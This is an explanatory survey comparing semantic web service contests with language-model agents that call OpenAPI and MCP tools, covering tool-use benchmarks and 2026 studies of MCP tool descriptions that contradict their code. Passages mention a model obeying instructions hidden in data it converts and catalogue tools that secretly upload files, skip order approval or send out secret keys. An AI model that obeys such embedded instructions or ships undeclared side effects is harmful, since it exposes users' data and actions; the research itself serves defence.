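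### The mediators

Six teams presented mediators in the first year. The workshops ranked five of them by how declarative they were, meaning how much they relied on descriptions that a general program interprets rather than on code written for the task. The organisers at first considered a declarative approach a sign of quality, because it should make a solution easier to adapt. The table lists the teams from most to least declarative.

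| Team | How it built the mediator | What it adapted automatically |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR-S (Wright State University) | SAWSDL annotations and a planner | Nearly everything |
| WSMX (DERI) | WSMO descriptions and a general state machine | Part of the work, especially changes in the order of calls |
| WebML (Milan) | Graphical models with some semantic components | Message import and export, and parts of the process |
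| jABC (Dortmund and Potsdam) | Components generated from WSDL files, which an engineer arranged in a diagram | New message formats, but not several items per order |
| DIANE (Jena) | Handwritten adapters and a BPEL flow | New message formats, but not several items per order |
| Swashup (IBM) | Ruby on Rails code | Unranked, because it had not quite solved the basic task |

Highly ranked teams did not always solve many problems. METEOR-S came first, but Petrie credits it only with the first mediation problem. The teams from Milan, DERI and Jena solved the most mediation and discovery problems, although Jena ranked last. The Jena team had designed DIANE for discovery and built its mediator in the conventional way. The mediator still adapted to new message formats by itself, and the team only had to edit the BPEL flow when orders could contain several items. This does not show that automation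 was a handicap, because there were so few teams and the number of problems each solved also depended on how much time it had.

Changes in the order of calls were harder to automate than changes in format. This is probably because a tool can generate new converters from the format given in a new WSDL file, but the file does not specify that Moon requires a separate call for each item. WSMX had an advantage because its state machine applied general rules to whatever data was available. In principle, a rule for adding an item can apply once or ten times without anyone rewriting it. The jABC team later built a second mediator that also solved the first problem, using software to generate the workflow from constraints in temporal logic.

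### Finding a shipper

In the first discovery scenario, a program had to choose among five fictional shipping companies and place an order. The task had five levels:

1. Find a shipper that serves the destination.
2. Calculate prices and weights.
3. Request a quote from a shipper that does not publish its prices.
4. Send two packages, although the services accept only one per call.
5. Meet deadlines for collection and delivery.

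For example, a customer in California wants to send a 40-pound package to Bristol. A shipper called Racer serves 46 countries and accepts packages of up to 70 pounds. For Europe, it charges $41 plus $6.75 per pound, and collection costs $12.50. By actual weight, the price is $41 + 40 × $6.75 + $12.50 = $323.50. To calculate this, the program needs facts that an ontology can supply, such as that Bristol is in the United Kingdom and that the European rate applies there. The program also has to reject shippers that do not serve the UK, and those whose weight limit the package exceeds because they count bulky packages as heavier than they are.

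Another scenario added preferences. A customer wants a MacBook for around $1,500 and prefers a black one unless the white one is at least $100 cheaper. The program should pick one shop's white MacBook for $1,449 over another shop's black one for $1,699.

Fewer teams attempted discovery than mediation. By November 2006, the workshops had evaluated only the first four levels of the shipping task. The tasks also avoided one of the main difficulties of discovery, which is matching requests to services when they are described in different words. Blake, Cabral and colleagues (2012) point out in *Semantic Web Services: Advancement through Evaluation* that the same people generally wrote both descriptions. For example, a team that had listed "rooms" in a service was unlikely to request "accommodation".

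### Code, declarations and surprises

To find out whether semantic methods reduced programmers' work, the organisers needed a way to measure that work. They first tried to establish whether a team had changed its program's code or only its declarations, the descriptions on which the code acts, but they found no objective way to separate the two. In the programming language Lisp, for example, code and data have the same form. Redrawing a jABC workflow diagram can likewise count as rewriting the program or as giving new input to an unchanged program. The workshops decided such cases by consensus, which did not satisfy every team.

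This difficulty weakens the case for semantic services, which depended on people writing descriptions instead of programs. If writing a description can be a kind of programming, doing so may not save work.

The organisers learned something similar from their own tasks, which they had described in English to avoid favouring any team's language. They needed several rounds of discussion with developers to clarify these descriptions. Petrie and colleagues concluded that "a fair amount of the solution to the problems is its formal description". This supports the semantic web researchers' belief that precise descriptions prevent misunderstandings, but it also suggests that whoever writes the descriptions does much of the work that the software was supposed to save. The teams did little to share this work by reusing each other's formal descriptions, although the organisers encouraged them to "steal"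 from one another.

The organisers also struggled to keep the variations of a task secret. At first, a team had to submit its code before it could see them, but this was hard to enforce, and new teams could prepare for variations that were already public. At the Stanford workshop in November 2007, the organisers instead tried giving teams a new "surprise" variation of a task to solve overnight. If a team that had earned a check mark for the original task also solved the surprise variation, it got a plus sign next to the check mark.

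One participant, from Jena, wrote a solution from scratch in Java in about two hours. An ordinary programming language was enough to deal with a sudden change in a task of this size. The organisers hoped that a much larger scenario would show the advantages of other methods, because many customers, suppliers and shippers would interact and a programmer could not easily start again.

*SWS Challenge Testbed Incubator Methodology Report* (Petrie, 2008) recommends giving teams the surprise no more than about two days in advance and requiring their new solution to work on the original task too. These conditions make it more likely that a team has adapted its system instead of writing a separate program, but the team may simply have a very good programmer. After two years of workshops, the organisers had found no completely objective method.

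The organisers conclude in the 2009 book that the Challenge "has not yet proven" semantics to be a superior software engineering technology. No team had solved all the problems, and every team had found even the simplest one much harder than expected. At least one had worked for a long time without solving any. The organisers blame much of this on immature web service tools, which made the tasks difficult with or without semantics. Several organisers had a stake in the outcome, so this conclusion does not come from opponents of the idea. Küster worked on DIANE and Margaria on jABC, and DERI both supported and entered the Challenge.

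The Challenge continued in 2008 with at least three new teams and was still running in 2012. Even then, Blake and colleagues considered it very hard to choose a semantic approach for a real problem. In the foreword to their book, Fensel, a founder of WSMO, calls semantic web services "mostly an academic exercise" compared with other uses of the semantic web.

### Contests with prepared collections

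Two other contests tested narrower skills and gave clearer scores. The IEEE's Web Services Challenge, which began in 2005, tested composition. *The Web Service Challenge* (Bleul, Weise and Geihs, 2008) describes the 2008 edition, which the three helped to run after competing in earlier years. Their software generated an ontology and a large set of service descriptions with annotated inputs and outputs. The set contained several valid solutions, along with services that might look useful but were not part of any solution. Each contestant's program received some starting data and a list of the data it had to obtain, and had to find a combination of services that could produce the second from the first. It earned points for using few services, needing few steps and finishing quickly.

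Tsinghua University won with 46 of 54 points, followed by the University of Groningen with 38 and Pennsylvania State University with 24. Five other teams took part. In the last test, Tsinghua's program took 0.4 seconds to find a composition of 46 services in seven steps. Groningen's took about four minutes to find one with only 37 services but 17 steps, and Pennsylvania State's found none.

Bleul and colleagues believed that their tests closely resembled real industrial systems, but the tests did not resemble the public web, where Fan and Kambhampati had found no composition of more than two operations. The contest also judged only the plan. The descriptions had no preconditions or effects, and no program had to carry out its composition, so failures such as a hotel refusing a booking could not occur.

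The S3 Contest, short for Semantic Service Selection, tested discovery. Matthias Klusch of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, founded it in 2006 with researchers from several other institutions. Each program received a request and ranked the services in a collection by how well they fitted it. *5th International Semantic Service Selection Contest* (Klusch, König-Ries and colleagues, 2013) gives the results for 2012. The OWL-S collection contained 1,083 services and 42 requests, and people had judged which services were relevant to each request. The main score was average precision, which is 1 if a program ranks all the relevant services above all the others. The table gives four of the ten results.

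| Program | Method | Average precision | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSeM | Logic, text similarity and machine learning | 0.92 | 2.3 seconds |
| iSeM-TSM1 | Text similarity and the structure of the ontology, without logical reasoning | 0.86 | 4.4 seconds |
| XSSD | Logic and text similarity | 0.80 | 0.1 seconds |
| SPARQLent | Logic alone | 0.61 | 0.6 seconds |

The best program combined logic with other methods, but iSeM-TSM1, which used no logical reasoning, did far better than a program that used logic alone. iSeM-TSM1 still depended on providers' semantic annotations, because it used terms and structure from the ontologies. On a similar collection of SAWSDL descriptions, iSeM came first with 0.842, just ahead of LOG4SWS from Darmstadt with 0.837. LOG4SWS answered in a quarter of a second, while iSeM took more than ten seconds.

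Only about 15% of the OWL-S services had preconditions and effects, and only three of the ten programs used them. Klusch and colleagues use a request to open a closed door to show what the other seven missed. One service opens doors and another closes them, but both take a door as input and return no output. A program that compares only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them, so it ranks the right one first only by luck. Similarly, a service that confirms a hotel booking and one that cancels it might both need only a reservation number.

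A high score in the S3 Contest meant that a program ranked descriptions much as the human judges did. The programs never called the services, so the score could not show whether a description was true or whether the service would work. It also didn't account for the work of writing the descriptions, since the contest supplied them. Blake and colleagues call the collections artificial and mention concerns about their quality.

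In the mid-2010s, Klusch, Kapahnke and colleagues found in *Semantic Web Service Search* that the web still had no central public directory of semantic services. The public collections they name are test sets, including the two from the S3 Contest. They also noted that researchers had not yet thoroughly compared the benefits of semantic search with the extra work it requires.

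## Language models reading API specifications

Language models can follow the plain-language documentation that earlier programs could not use. An agent can work from the OpenAPI files and help texts that providers already publish for developers, so nobody has to write a formal description first.

### The tool-calling loop

An agent usually gets from an API specification to a finished task as follows:

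1. A converter turns each operation in the specification into a tool. The operation's identifier becomes the tool's name, its summary becomes the description, and its input fields become the parameters.
2. If there are too many tools for the model to consider at once, a search program selects the ones that best fit the request.
3. The model chooses one of these tools, or decides that it doesn't need any.
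4. The model fills in the parameters, using the request and any earlier results.
5. The software around the model adds login details, sends the call and gives the model the result or error message as text.
6. The model either returns to step 3 for the next call or answers the user.

Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues describe a converter that also puts a sample input in each description, so the model has a pattern to imitate (*Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs*).

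The search in step 2 usually uses embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search program compares the numbers for the request with those for each tool's description and returns the closest matches. A request for "accommodation" can therefore find a tool that lists "rooms" without an ontology connecting the two words.

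Steps 3 to 6 follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Unlike SHOP2, which worked out a whole plan before booking anything, a ReAct agent chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one. This lets it respond to unexpected results, but it may reserve the room in Vienna before finding out that the flight is full.

### Two date formats and no ontology

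Suppose two people want to fly overnight from New York to Vienna on 3 October 2027 and stay for three nights. The airline and the hotel service offer these tools, here in shortened form:

```json
{ "name": "search_flights",
  "description": "Find flights. All dates are DD/MM/YYYY.",
  "parameters": ["from", "to", "date", "pax"] }

{ "name": "find_rooms",
  "description": "List free hotel rooms. Dates are MM/DD/YYYY.",
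  "parameters": ["city", "check_in", "check_out", "guests"] }
```

The agent calls `search_flights` first and uses the reply to fill in the parameters of `find_rooms`.

| What the model knows | Hotel's parameter | Value it fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's reply: `"to": "VIE"` | `city` | Vienna |
| Airline's reply: `"arrives": "04/10/2027"` | `check_in` | 10/04/2027 |
| Traveller's request: three nights | `check_out` | 10/07/2027 |
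| Airline's reply: `"pax": 2` | `guests` | 2 |

VIE is the code for Vienna's airport, and "pax" is travel trade shorthand for passengers. Both are common in language models' training text, so nobody has to declare that `pax` corresponds to `guests`. The model also has to work out that the hotel stay starts on the day the flight arrives, not the day it leaves. With SAWSDL, somebody would have written conversion scripts for both services and pointed both files to the same travel ontology.

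However, nothing checks the model's conversion. If the model copied the airline's date unchanged, the hotel would read 04/10/2027 as 10 April. That is a valid date, so the call would succeed and return rooms for the wrong season. The model also does the conversion anew for each call, so it may not convert dates the same way every time, as a tested script would.

### From Gorilla to StableToolBench

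Gorilla and ToolLLM, both from 2023, were early attempts to connect language models to large catalogues of APIs. Their developers generated examples of API calls and trained models on them. ToolLLM covered more than 16,000 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. Its developers had ChatGPT write much of the training data, which was far cheaper than paying people to write it. But *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ToolLLM team itself reported flaws in a large fraction of its generated requests and solutions.

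Live APIs also changed, failed or disappeared, so a model's score could depend on the day it was tested. StableToolBench (2024) addressed this by storing API responses on a virtual server and replaying them. A 2025 extension imitated more than 7,000 real APIs.

Kamiński and colleagues measured how much the tools on MCP servers change by repeating 246 recorded sequences of calls on live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% gave the same result. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different, and only 0.4% had clearly broken, for example because the format had changed. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers could not determine. Developer tools returned the same result 90% of the time, compared with 19–25% for search-based scholarly and government sources.

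Many of these changes are harmless, since a flight search should return new fares, but a tester cannot grade an agent's answer against one recorded months ago. Taverna's workflows had a different problem, because the services they depended on often disappeared.

### Composing services from OpenAPI files

Some researchers on service composition are now using language models to tackle the old problem. *Adopting Large Language Models to Automated System Integration* (Pesl, 2025) describes Compositio Prompto, a system Pesl developed with Marco Aiello and others at the University of Stuttgart. The model receives a task in plain language, the OpenAPI files of the available services, and schemas for the input and output of the finished composition. It then writes a Python program that calls the services. A programmer can read and test this program before deploying it, and can reuse it, whereas a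 ReAct agent makes its calls as it goes along.

In a case study from the car industry, only models with more than 70 billion parameters solved any tasks perfectly. Even a model with 8 billion came close to the researchers' hand-written solutions, and Pesl concludes that a programmer could finish such code with little work. The models were from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. Pesl planned a benchmark for complete compositions next.

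The length of the files was a more basic difficulty. Spotify's OpenAPI file alone was too long for GPT-4o, a leading model of the time. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Service Discovery* (Pesl, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested ways to select the relevant operations beforehand. For each of eleven industries, a language model invented five services with ten operations each and wrote requests that each required about five of these 50 operations. Five versions of the test gave 550 requests in total.

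The number of candidates the search returned made the biggest difference. With 20 candidates, one of the better methods found 84% of the necessary operations, along with many irrelevant ones. An agent that could see all 50 operations found 87%, with fewer irrelevant ones. If its misses were independent, the agent would find all five operations a request needs only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

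The invented services were probably simpler than real ones. Pesl and colleagues also tested the agent on the real APIs of Spotify (40 operations) and the film database TMDB (54 operations). The agent missed noticeably more on these APIs when it could see every operation, possibly because many were similar.

*SCCGBench* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested discovery on a larger set of real APIs. The researchers searched public GitHub repositories for code that calls RapidAPI services, then asked models to write the same calls from a short request, such as "get the current weather for a city". They counted a call as correct if it had the right service address, operation and HTTP method, and scored parameters separately. They intercepted each call before it reached the real service. The table shows how often two of the models were correct on the 612 test cases.

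| What the model received | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Documentation found by keyword search | 20.1% | 20.3% |
| Documentation found with embeddings | 23–27% | 26–28% |
| The correct documentation | 76–82% | 89% |

When the models had only the request, about 70% of their calls went to the wrong service. This figure makes them look worse than they are, because the test accepted only one service per request. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called OpenWeatherMap's well-known public API instead of a little-known RapidAPI version, but a traveller might still have got a usable forecast.

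The gap between the last two rows is more informative because it shows that models could usually write the call once they had the right documentation, but the search often failed to find it. Even the embedding searches returned the right operation in their first ten results only slightly more than half the time. The main obstacle in Fan and Kambhampati's survey had been missing text, whereas here the text existed but the search had to find it among the documentation for 850 APIs.

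### Benchmarks with several MCP servers

Two large benchmarks test whether agents can combine tools from different MCP servers. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks written by people, most of which take three to six tool calls, and the requests do not name any tools. In one task, a user wants the abstract of a research paper on advertising and the start date and location of their own most successful campaign. Scale AI, which produced the benchmark, reports on its results page how two models handled this task. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in the wrong data source and stopped without finding it. GPT-5 found it in a Notion database and identified a three-way tie for first place.

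DynamicMCPBench generates its tasks automatically. An agent first pursues a goal on live servers. If it succeeds, a language model turns a recording of the run into a task, with a list of effects that any solution must produce. Other agents then attempt the task in a replayed copy of the environment.

| | MCP-Atlas | DynamicMCPBench |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 36 servers, 1,000 tasks | 121 servers, 750 tasks |
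| Tools on offer | 10–25, including 5–10 distractors | The necessary tools and some distractors |
| Condition for success | Answer covers at least 75% of the expected facts | All three attempts produce the required effects |
| Best score | 88.1% (Muse Spark 1.1) | 51.2% (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 50.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 41.1% |

The MCP-Atlas scores are from late October 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.2%, close behind the leader. In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.5 had led with 62.3%. Part of the 26-point rise in the top score comes from changes to the benchmark. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the language model that grades the answers, began to retry calls after temporary errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 scores 69.8% under the new rules, so these changes account for about 7.5 of the 26 points.

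Kamiński and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models on DynamicMCPBench, and their scoring is strict, so the lower scores there do not mean that the best agents fail half the time. An agent fails a task if it finds a valid solution that the original recording did not contain, because the replay has no stored response for its calls. They also found 104 tasks whose reference solutions did not pass reliably. Without these tasks, every model's score rises by about six points.

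Longer chains of calls were much harder. On average, the 24 models solved 39% of tasks that needed one or two tools, 23% of those that needed three or four, and 13% of those that needed at least five. The models rarely called the right tool on the wrong server. They did best when they only had to tell similar tools apart and worst when they had to choose among servers and combine several steps.

Scale AI's analysis of failures on MCP-Atlas appears to predate the newest models. In 36% of failed tasks, the model did not call any tools, often because it did not identify them as useful. In another 26%, it started correctly but stopped before finishing. Wrong parameters caused 14% of failures, including errors in date formats and units like those in the Vienna example.

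*MCP-Persona* (2026) tested agents on simulated personal applications, and none exceeded 50% accuracy. Most models did best with email and worst at finding and editing content in long documents. Tasks that involved several applications were also harder.

The two large benchmarks mostly test whether agents can look things up. Only 12% of the tasks in DynamicMCPBench change anything on a server, and MCP-Atlas grades factual answers. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely make bookings, where a mistake may be hard to undo.

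### Why converted APIs make poor tools

A converter can turn an OpenAPI file into tools within seconds, but the results are often disappointing. One reason is that an API can have so many operations that they may not all fit into a model's input. Jira, a platform for managing service requests, has more than 900. Another is that providers wrote the text for developers, who can consult other pages, ask a colleague or experiment. Descriptions of parameters are often vague or missing, and inputs may have several levels of nested fields.

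Agarwal and colleagues at IBM Research studied this problem in a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. They had a language model write better descriptions, using clues such as an operation's name, HTTP method and allowed values. They then tested four versions of each tool. The first kept the original text, and the others successively added a better tool description, parameter descriptions and example values.

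The harder of the two test sets had 86 operations from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers. The table compares the original text with the fullest version.

| Model | Chose the right tool | Parameters with incorrect values |
|---|---|---|
| Granite, 8 billion parameters | 71.8% → 65.3% | 5.3% → 8.0% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 90.3% → 91.2% | 19.1% → 12.0% |
| Llama, 405 billion | 91.3% → 92.0% | 11.3% → 13.7% |

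Longer descriptions clearly helped only the middle model, mainly with tool parameters. They seem to have confused the smallest model. The largest tended to write numbers and nested objects as plain text, whatever the description specified. The new descriptions did help the search program, which returned the right Kubernetes tool among its first three results 82% of the time with descriptions of both the tool and its parameters, up from 71% with the original text.

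In a separate test with 46 IT support tools, agents did 27% better with generated descriptions than with almost none, and about as well as with descriptions that developers had carefully written and tested. Generated descriptions seem most useful where providers wrote very little. They cannot supply facts that the specification does not imply, such as a cancellation fee. The models tested were fairly old, and stronger ones may need less help.

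Error messages cause similar trouble. Under the MCP specification, they are meant to help a model correct its mistakes, but many servers pass on messages written for developers. Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 messages from 150 widely used servers for *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. Of these, 949 included instructions for what to do next, such as running a command or opening a web page, that many agents cannot follow.

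Xu and Wu then tested five OpenAI models that could act only through the server's tools. When a login had expired and the message recommended a terminal command, the agents recovered in only 45% of tasks. Recommending the command reduced recovery by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 69 for the much newer GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because the newer model followed the instruction more faithfully, even though it had no terminal. Agents recovered in 84% of tasks when the message instead named the server's login tool, a change an airline could make by editing one sentence.

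Better descriptions do not help if the tools divide the work badly. Missier and colleagues had encountered this problem with life-science services. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) studies it by giving agents the same mock service split into coarser or finer sets of tools and recording errors, time-outs and power use. *AT-AT* (2026) uses records of agents' work to improve tools automatically, and includes tests on three company MCP servers.

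### Testing the comparison with semantic web services

For Polleres and colleagues, automating discovery, composition and mediation with language models costs declarative control as well as transparency. Declarative control means that people can state rules about how services should work together and have software enforce them. Their comparison looks roughly like this:

| | Semantic web services | Agents with MCP |
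|---|---|---|
| Description | Formal logic | Plain language and a schema |
| Discovery | Reasoning over descriptions | Mostly a fixed set of tools |
| Composition | Planning algorithms | ReAct and similar methods |
| Mediation | Explicit mediators | Implicit, inside the model |

The evidence is weakest for the claim that models have automated discovery. Polleres and colleagues themselves note that agents mostly receive a fixed set of tools, which makes discovery trivial. MCP-Atlas likewise offers at most 25 tools per task. When Kamiński and colleagues hid the necessary tools in a catalogue of 1,168, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 percentage points. Together with Wang and colleagues' findings on search, this suggests that models choose well from a short list but still have difficulty finding an unfamiliar service among many.

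The evidence for composition is stronger. The best agents now solve most MCP-Atlas tasks, which require combining real services that nobody has described in logic. Unlike Sirin and colleagues' planner, however, these agents cannot guarantee a correct plan even when the descriptions are correct.

Mediation also seems to work well, since agents could not score so highly if they often failed to pass data from one service to another. But the benchmarks do not measure mediation separately. Polleres and colleagues consider it an open question whether language models can reconcile services that communicate in different ways, such as Blue and Moon in the Semantic Web Services Challenge. They also warn that a model may obey instructions hidden in the data it converts.

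Language model agents are less transparent than reasoning programs. A reasoning program can list the statements that led to a match. An agent's log records which tools it called but does not reliably show why it preferred them, and Pesl and colleagues could only suggest reasons why their agent overlooked operations. The older systems were not always easy to understand either, as Baryannis complained.

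Repeated tests show the loss of control most clearly. In DynamicMCPBench, even the strongest models had a success rate 7 to 8 percentage points higher for a single attempt than for succeeding in all three attempts at a task. The replayed environment was identical each time, so the agents must have acted differently. A traveller who made the same request twice could therefore get a complete trip only once.

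### Contracts and planners

Polleres and colleagues propose restoring some control through explicit contracts that state what a tool can do in a form software can check. They also recommend drawing on older planning research. A ReAct agent follows a single sequence of steps, while a conditional planner prepares a branch for each possible outcome, such as the flight selling out. A conformant planner, such as the General Planning Tool (GPT) from 2001, looks for a plan that works in every case.

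Contracts would bring back the question of who writes them. DynamicMCPBench suggests that a language model could, although Kamiński and colleagues designed it for another purpose. Its task specifications resemble the effects in OWL-S. They state what a solution must bring about, what it must avoid, and which steps depend on others. A language model writes them from recordings of successful runs, and software discards the ones that their own recordings do not satisfy, about a quarter of the total. The researchers checked 100 of the remaining specifications by hand and found that 98.9% of the requirements matched something in the recording, and that all the matching requirements were necessary for the task.

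These specifications describe what tools did, so they do not depend on a provider's honesty or effort. But they cover particular tasks and cannot be used to predict what a tool will do with other inputs. For now they serve only to grade agents after they have acted, and nobody has shown that an agent could use them to check a plan before carrying it out.

*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) gives agents a world model, which predicts what tools will return. SHOP2 simulated bookings in a similar way, but it relied on declared effects instead of a model's predictions. With a world model, an agent could anticipate a seat hold that the airline didn't declare, or miss one that it did. The tests covered only 24 tasks, with two or three servers each, because some of the tools charge for calls.

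In *OWL-S Grounding Parameters Matching by Means of LLM*, Redavid, Bernasconi and Ferilli keep the formal planner and use a language model only for a detail that the planner cannot handle. The planner treats each OWL-S service as a rule from preconditions to effects, and searches for chains of rules that reach the goal. In their one example, it connects a service that finds a book, one that provides information about it and one that orders it as an e-book. The first service returns the book's ISBN as text, but the second requires an integer. They asked DeepSeek V3 to resolve this mismatch, and it wrote a WSDL description of a converter.

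Redavid and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible, but the converter would not work for most books. The integer type in the WSDL files has a maximum of 2,147,483,647, which is too small for a modern 13-digit ISBN. This fault was already in the second service's description, and DeepSeek reproduced it. The second service also requires the author's name, which the first does not supply. DeepSeek's converter lists the author among its outputs, although none of its inputs includes it. A short program that compared the two lists of fields would have found the missing author before the converter was used.

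## Tool descriptions checked against their code

Agents cannot see the code behind a tool, so they have to trust its description. Researchers can often check the description against the code, because many MCP servers are open source. In 2026 several groups did this for thousands of descriptions. Outsiders could rarely do the same for services in the old public registries, because those services ran on their providers' own computers.

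*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this problem. One example is a tool described only as looking up the weather, whose code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Even if the forecast is correct, a traveller who asks about Vienna unknowingly leaves a record of the question.

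### Seven kinds of inconsistency

Shi and colleagues treat a tool *T* as a pair of a description and a piece of code. The description includes the tool's name and parameter schema as well as its text. In their definition, Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings:

```
DCI(T)  :=  (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act)  or  (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
```

A tool is inconsistent with its description if its function differs from the one described, or if it has an effect that the description does not disclose. The first condition is stricter, so a tool that does less than it promises is inconsistent, but a hotel tool that warns of a cancellation fee it never charges would not be.

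The definition covers four kinds of mismatched function and three kinds of undeclared side effect. The examples are all variations on a file-search tool.

| Kind | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
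| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches them by name |
| Heavy use of resources | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Change of state | Search local files by name | Also lets every user of the computer alter the folder |
| Data leak | Search local files by name | Also uploads the query to a remote server |

The kinds overlap, since a tool that secretly searches cloud storage also sends the query to an outside server, so the first example could also count as a data leak. It is also unclear how much detail a description should include. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (2026) proposes a way to separate coarse descriptions from security problems in agent skills, which are folders of instructions and code that an agent loads when it needs them. A description is merely coarse if it mentions a summary report but not the particular file the skill writes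 it to. A skill crosses a security boundary when it is described as analysing files but also reads a secret key and sends it to an outside address.

### How the checker works

The researchers built a program, DCIChecker, that compares each description with the code in five steps:

1. It finds the tools in a server's source code and collects their names, schemas and texts.
2. For each tool, it gathers the main function and the project's own functions that this one calls, up to three levels down. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of stored passwords.
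3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the description and the code are consistent.
4. It separately asks the same model to look for inconsistencies.
5. If the two answers differ, even only on the kind of inconsistency, a third prompt weighs both explanations and decides. This prompt tells the model to disregard trivial differences.

The opposed prompts are necessary because models tend to give the answer a question suggests. In a test on 400 real tools, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent ones. The second found all of them, but 53 of the 250 tools it flagged were consistent. The two prompts disagreed on 153 tools.

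DCIChecker reads only what is in the server's repository and does not run the code. An MCP server for a hotel may do little more than pass requests to the hotel's web API, so its code would show a request going to the hotel but not the charge to the card, which would happen on the hotel's own computers. A fare tool that causes an airline to hold a seat would probably pass the check too, since its code only requests a fare.

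### How many descriptions are wrong

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 (11.3%) had no description. Python's MCP software can take the description from the comment at the top of a function, so a programmer who leaves out the comment may not realise that the agent will get no description. Descriptions were missing more often in 2004, when almost half of public web services had no text on any operation.

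DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the other 17,030 tools, or 11.2%. It flagged at least one tool on 35% of the servers. Overclaiming was the most common kind of mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, perhaps because developers describe features they plan to add. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, but more cases may have them, because each case was counted only under its main kind.

To test the checker, the researchers drew 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools at random and labelled them by hand. They found eight false alarms and five missed inconsistencies, and report a recall of 97%, meaning that the checker caught 97% of the inconsistent tools in the sample. But flagged tools made up half of the sample and only 11% of the full collection. The sample therefore gives too little weight to misses, and the reported recall is too high for the full collection. The table scales the results for both halves up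 to the full collection. Its last row is a new calculation from the published figures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the sample | 200 | 200 |
| Inconsistent tools in the sample | 192 (96%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Tools in the full collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Inconsistent tools implied in the full collection | 1,831 | 378 |

Recall is 192 ÷ (192 + 5) ≈ 97% in the sample, but 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83% in the full collection. The share of inconsistent tools rises from 11.2% to 2,209 ÷ 17,030 ≈ 13%. The full-collection estimates are imprecise because they are based on only five misses. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which puts recall in the full collection between 68% and 94% and the share of inconsistent tools between 11% and 16%.

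The same correction shows how much the arbitration step contributes. In the sample, 79% of the second prompt's flags were right, but fewer than 40% would be right in the full collection, where consistent tools are far more common.

The more tools an agent uses, the more likely it is that at least one has a description that doesn't match its code. If 11.2% of tools have this problem and a task needs five tools chosen independently, the chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.888⁵ ≈ 45%. With the corrected figure of 13%, the chance is about 50%.

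However, tools are not independent, because inconsistencies cluster on certain servers. About 8% of servers (183) account for 60% of the flagged tools. If all five tools came from one server picked at random, the chance of meeting a flagged tool would be at most 35%, because only 35% of servers have any. Someone who has installed one of the 183 servers might meet a flagged tool on most tasks. People also do not install servers at random, so these percentages do not predict what a particular user will experience.

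### Mismatches in practice

Shi and colleagues inspected real cases by hand to see what they could lead to. One tool is described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates. Another is described as requiring the user to approve each order on a cryptocurrency exchange, but it submits orders directly. A third is supposed to convert PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service. A fourth is supposed only to repeat a message, but its reply includes a secret key from the computer it runs on.

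Undeclared side effects may matter more than their 24.8% share suggests, because an agent that receives a correctly converted PDF has no sign that the file has left the computer. But it can see that something is wrong if it asks for the weather and receives exchange rates, and many overclaims will only result in a failed call.

These consequences are inferences from the code, since the researchers did not run the tools against live systems. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) questions this kind of inference. In one of its examples, a skill's documentation requires the program to sort the data in a fixed way before plotting them, but the code does not sort them. Such a mismatch can matter only if the agent's task reaches that part of the skill, and the result also depends on how the agent responds. Even then, the chart may be correct if the data are already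 in the right order.

### Two larger surveys

Li, Ma and colleagues had already surveyed 10,240 servers in *Don't believe everything you read* (2026). Their program, MCPDiff, uses a language model to summarise what the code does and what the documentation describes, then compares the summaries using embeddings. In about 13% of the servers, the documentation covered less than 80% of what the code could do.

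This figure matches the corrected one for DCIChecker, but the two measure different things. Li and colleagues scored whole servers rather than individual tools and deliberately ignored overclaims. They also compared the code with files such as the README, which people read before installing a server, as well as with the text the agent receives. For example, the documentation of a server for the brokerage Longport does not mention that the server can submit and cancel orders. This may surprise the person who installs it, but the agent may still see an accurate description of the order tool.

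Of the 105 servers with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, 26 (25%) had descriptions that matched their code poorly, compared with 14% of servers with fewer than ten stars. Only two of the 26 were severe mismatches. Poor matches may be more common among popular projects because they have more features to document. About 22% of the servers listed on mcpmarket matched poorly, twice the share on MCP World.

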